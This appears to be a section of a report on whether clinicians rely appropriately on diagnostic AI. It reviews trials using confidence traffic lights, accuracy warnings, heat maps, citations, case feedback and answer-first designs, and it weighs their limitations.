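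The X-ray result also depends on how the radiologists behaved in a short experiment with an unfamiliar tool. If they had correctly combined their own opinions with the AI's, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI. The lung-clot records show that radiologists' responses to alerts can change a great deal within two years, but they don't show whether the responses improve. A hospital that separates the roles because its staff discount a new tool should repeat the comparison after they have used it for a while.

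Separation makes most sense when the clinician and the software read the same image for a single finding and the software's confidence is high. It makes less sense when the clinician has information the software lacks, such as a recent operation or an earlier clot, because combining two opinions is more useful when they share less evidence. Agarwal and colleagues also doubt that their conclusion applies to generative AI. A doctor can ask an LLM to explain its diagnosis or give it missing information, whereas the radiologists in their experiment saw only a list of probabilities.

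## Whether information about a system improves clinicians' reliance on it

Clinicians may follow wrong outputs and dismiss correct ones partly because they don't know how reliable their software is. A hospital could tell them how often it is right overall, how likely it is to be right in a given case, why it gave its answer, or whether its past answers proved correct.

Information about a system is useful only if it leads clinicians to reject more wrong outputs without rejecting too many correct ones. A warning that only makes them more suspicious could do harm, because most of a good tool's outputs are correct.

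### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of information together in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. In an earlier trial, such errors misled physicians despite 20 hours of AI training.

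The control group saw the recommendations alone. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a percentage rating and a coloured light. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

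- **Red:** the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
- **Orange:** the average was above that accuracy but below 100%.
- **Green:** all three models were 100% confident.

For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% would average about 82%, and the light would be red.

The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14.0 points after adjustment. The cues may therefore have prevented about half of that drop, but the comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

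We can't tell which cue helped, because every physician in the treatment group saw both. Separating their effects would take four groups: one with neither cue, one with each cue alone, and one with both. I suspect the light accounted for most of the benefit, because the benchmark figure was the same for all six cases and so couldn't show which three recommendations were wrong.

The light may also work less well on real errors than on planted ones. GPT-5.1 was rating advice that the researchers had altered, so it had a good chance of disagreeing with it. If ChatGPT-5.1 makes a mistake of its own, GPT-5.1 may well make the same mistake when rating the answer. If the other two models also share the error, the physician would see a reassuring colour beside bad advice.

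A red light is also more likely to be a false alarm when errors are rarer. Suppose it appears on 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of correct ones. When half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 80% of red lights mark a real error. When only 10% are wrong, about 31% of red lights do, so a physician who learned to reject everything marked red would reject more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

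### Stating how often the software is right

The best test of telling people only how accurate a system is used students, not clinicians. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked 175 university students to imagine they were clinicians and classify tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The students classified 60 samples with advice from an AI system that made systematic errors, then 25 more without it. Before starting, one group was told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was correct 80% of the time, and a third was told nothing about its accuracy.

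Students told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than students told that it was right 80% of the time, although the two figures are equivalent. They were also less likely to copy the AI's bias when they later worked alone. A radiologist may therefore check alerts more carefully after hearing that three in ten are false than after hearing that seven in ten are right.

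A general warning about possible errors and bias also helped in a later experiment. But in a third, students who received the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than students who worked without AI. People could do this task well on their own, so a warning that made them ignore the AI would have done little harm, whereas ignoring a good tool in a hospital can mean missing a disease.

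Accuracy figures can raise or lower people's trust in a system. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI and describe one in which sharing performance figures increased trust. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment outside medicine in which such figures lowered trust, however the researchers worded them. Both results could be reasonable, because a figure of 80% should lower the confidence of someone who expected near-perfect accuracy and raise that of someone who expected accuracy no better than chance.

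Which accuracy figure clinicians are given also matters. A doctor quoted in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* had heard in a briefing that the software's sensitivity was "quite high" and felt reassured that X-rays it called normal probably were. Sensitivity alone doesn't show how often a normal result is right, so a better briefing would give the number of the last 1,000 X-rays called normal that turned out to be abnormal. Model cards could also provide accuracy figures, but they can't influence clinicians who don't open them.

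There is little evidence on whether it helps to show clinicians the software's confidence in each case. Jackson and colleagues found two such studies. In one, on heart tracings, showing the software's confidence improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when that confidence was high. In the other, explanations helped experts but not other clinicians when the software's confidence was low.

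### Heat maps on mammograms

Many developers try to improve reliance by showing clinicians the reasons for an output, often as a heat map over an image. In the Milan study that AuntMinnieEurope describes, six radiologists read mammograms without AI, then with AI, and then with AI and heat maps. The researchers secretly altered some of the AI's grades.

When radiologists saw the AI's grade before deciding, they followed 36.1% of the altered grades without heat maps and 17.8% with them. When they gave their own grade first, they abandoned a correct reading in 33.9% of altered cases without heat maps and 17.2% with them. On the unaltered examinations, their accuracy was 90.1% with AI and heat maps, compared with 86.2% unaided, so they weren't simply ignoring the AI.

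This is the most encouraging result for explanations, but the heat maps always came in the last round, after the radiologists had seen the same examinations twice and had more practice with the AI. The rounds were at least a month apart, which would have reduced the effect of memory but not necessarily of practice. A group that read twice with AI but without heat maps would have shown how much of the improvement came from the maps.

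Planted errors may also have made the heat maps look more useful than they are. If the researchers changed the grades but left the maps alone, a radiologist could have seen a suspicious grade beside a map that highlighted nothing suspicious. In a real software error, the same faulty analysis produces both the grade and the map, so they are more likely to agree.

### Explanations for sonographers

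In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues found much less benefit from more detailed explanations. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with explanations showing which parts of earlier images the model had identified as similar.

| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With the estimate and explanations |
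|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimates clearly helped the readers. Adding explanations did not significantly change accuracy, agreement or trust, but it made the readers slightly more confident. The model's average error on its own was 9.4 days, so the readers would have been more accurate using its estimates unchanged.

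With only ten readers, the study can't rule out a useful effect. The published averages and standard deviations imply that explanations could have reduced the error by up to seven days or increased it by up to four. Readers also responded very differently to the explanations. One reader's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% with explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Readers who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand predicted which readers would find them helpful.

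Results also varied across the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review. Of 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

Highlighting evidence in text can fail in a similar way. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that underlines possible signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees never reached the correct answer, even though they could read the underlined sentences. This is a reason for caution, but the published percentages imply that it happened in only four decisions, too few to give a reliable rate.

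### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

An LLM can support its answer with citations, which a doctor can check more easily than a heat map. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* tested this with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering. Forty-six physicians, nearly all qualified dermatologists, answered multiple-choice questions. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

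The table covers the cases in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were much more willing to follow CORA when they thought a citation supported its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. This doesn't prove that the citations persuaded them, because every physician saw citations, and those who already found an answer plausible may have judged its sources more generously.

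Relying on the citations was still sensible, because CORA's answers were right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question thought a citation supported the answer, compared with 65.8% of the time otherwise.

The physicians resisted 92% of the unsupported wrong answers, but they also often under-relied on CORA. It was right in 50 of the 75 cases in the right-hand column, and the physicians switched to its answer in only 17 of those 50. Across the whole table, they ended with the right answer in 141 of 219 cases, but would have been right in 171 if they had always switched to CORA's answer. Knowing CORA's overall record could have helped them more than looking harder at its sources, at least on questions like these.

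### Feedback after every case

Clinicians could also learn how much to rely on a tool by finding out when it was right. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each. In each case, they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was correct. They gained ten points for a good decision and lost ten for a bad one.

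Eleven of the 21 recommendations were wrong. Despite the feedback, participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so these figures may slightly understate how often participants accepted wrong recommendations and overstate how often they rejected correct ones.

Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway. Trust also fell by about half a point over the session, but only in one of the two sets of cases. Everyone received feedback, so the study can't show whether people would have done worse without it. None of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed had tested performance feedback.

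The participants still made the right decision in 66% of cases, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation. But they rejected wrong recommendations only about three times as often as correct ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation is as bad as rejecting a correct one, rejecting advice at those rates reduces errors only when fewer than about 75% of recommendations are correct. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, rejecting advice at the same rates would increase errors.

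A single result can also mislead clinicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an error, even though the system was performing as well as expected. If a tool's alerts are right 90% of the time, one false alert in ten is expected and is no reason to lose confidence in the tool.

A running total might therefore work better than case-by-case feedback. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had to track recoveries themselves, and many didn't notice that the drug worked equally well in both patient groups. A screen showing the two recovery rates side by side could have made that obvious, though the experiments didn't include such a screen.

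### Answering or rating before relying

Some designs change the order of work instead of adding information, by having clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This might make them less likely to adopt its mistakes, but it offered little protection in the Milan study. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists also answered first, and their accuracy rose only from 63% to 65% after they saw the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell by 7 points.

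Everett and colleagues' trial compared clinicians who saw GPT-4's analysis before answering with clinicians who answered before seeing it. Those who saw the analysis first scored 3 points higher overall, but the confidence interval ran from about 2 points lower to 8 points higher. They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference. They also took about a minute less per case, though that could be due to chance.

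These results don't show that seeing the AI's answer first is always better. GPT-4 was more accurate than the clinicians on these cases, so seeing its answer first would raise their scores if it made them follow the AI more. The same order could lower their scores if the AI were often wrong. A trial would have to vary both the order and the AI's accuracy to settle this.

Even if clinicians don't make better decisions when they record their own answer before seeing the software's, doing so gives the hospital the independent readings it needs to monitor the software. A random sample of cases would be enough for this monitoring.

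Hospitals could also ask clinicians to judge the AI's output before using it. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 medical histories, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis in half of the cases, and ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the list included it.

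The extra question didn't help. Physicians who answered it diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who answered it judged the list correctly only 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

The doctors' diagnoses were right in 54.5% of the cases where they had judged the AI's list correctly, and in about 21% of the others. Knowing the disease may explain both the right diagnosis and the right judgement of the list, because a doctor who recognises appendicitis can easily see whether it is listed. The difference therefore doesn't show that judging the AI better would lead to better diagnoses.

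### Attitudes that clinicians bring with them

Clinicians' prior attitudes to AI may matter more than these designs. Jackson and colleagues conclude that prior attitudes influenced how readily clinicians accepted AI recommendations in 10 of the 11 studies that examined them. The correctness of the advice also had a consistent effect, with wrong advice usually lowering performance. The effects of expertise and explanations were mixed.

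Vinas and colleagues' first experiment is an exception, because physicians' attitudes to AI didn't predict how often they treated patients. None of the studies in the review tested whether prior attitudes affect accuracy. Whether enthusiasm for AI helps or hurts accuracy may depend on how good the tool is.

A clinician's general attitude to AI, whether favorable or unfavorable, is a poor basis for deciding how much to trust a particular output. For example, a radiologist's dislike of AI is no reason to doubt an alert from software that is right 90% of the time at that hospital. Hospitals should therefore give clinicians a tool's track record before they form habits in using it, although no trial has yet shown that doing so makes clinicians more accurate.

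### Which views gain support

These results weaken the case for leaving each output to the clinician's judgement. Clinicians can partly distinguish good advice from bad, but explanations can make both more convincing. Radiologists in Milan followed about one in six altered grades even when shown heat maps.

A hospital has to measure an AI system's error rate on site before it can tell clinicians what the local rate is, which gives some support to the case for local checks. A published trial can supply a starting figure, but it may not match the local one. Clinicians may not use either figure well once they have it.

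These experiments support fixing roles in advance more than anything else, but only indirectly, because none of them compared better information with a different division of work. A hospital could combine the two by sending every recommendation with a red light to a second doctor instead of relying on the first to notice the warning. It would need to know how often red lights are false alarms, because too many could make the extra reviews take more time than they are worth.

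The evidence is also limited. The Milan study had six readers, the ultrasound study ten and the Japanese trial 20, and only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in ordinary care. A hospital could learn more by randomly varying what its own software displays. For a few months, half of its radiologists could see "three in ten alerts are false" beside each lung-clot alert while the others saw the alert alone. Experts could then review a sample of alerts to see whether the message led radiologists to accept fewer false alerts without missing more clots.
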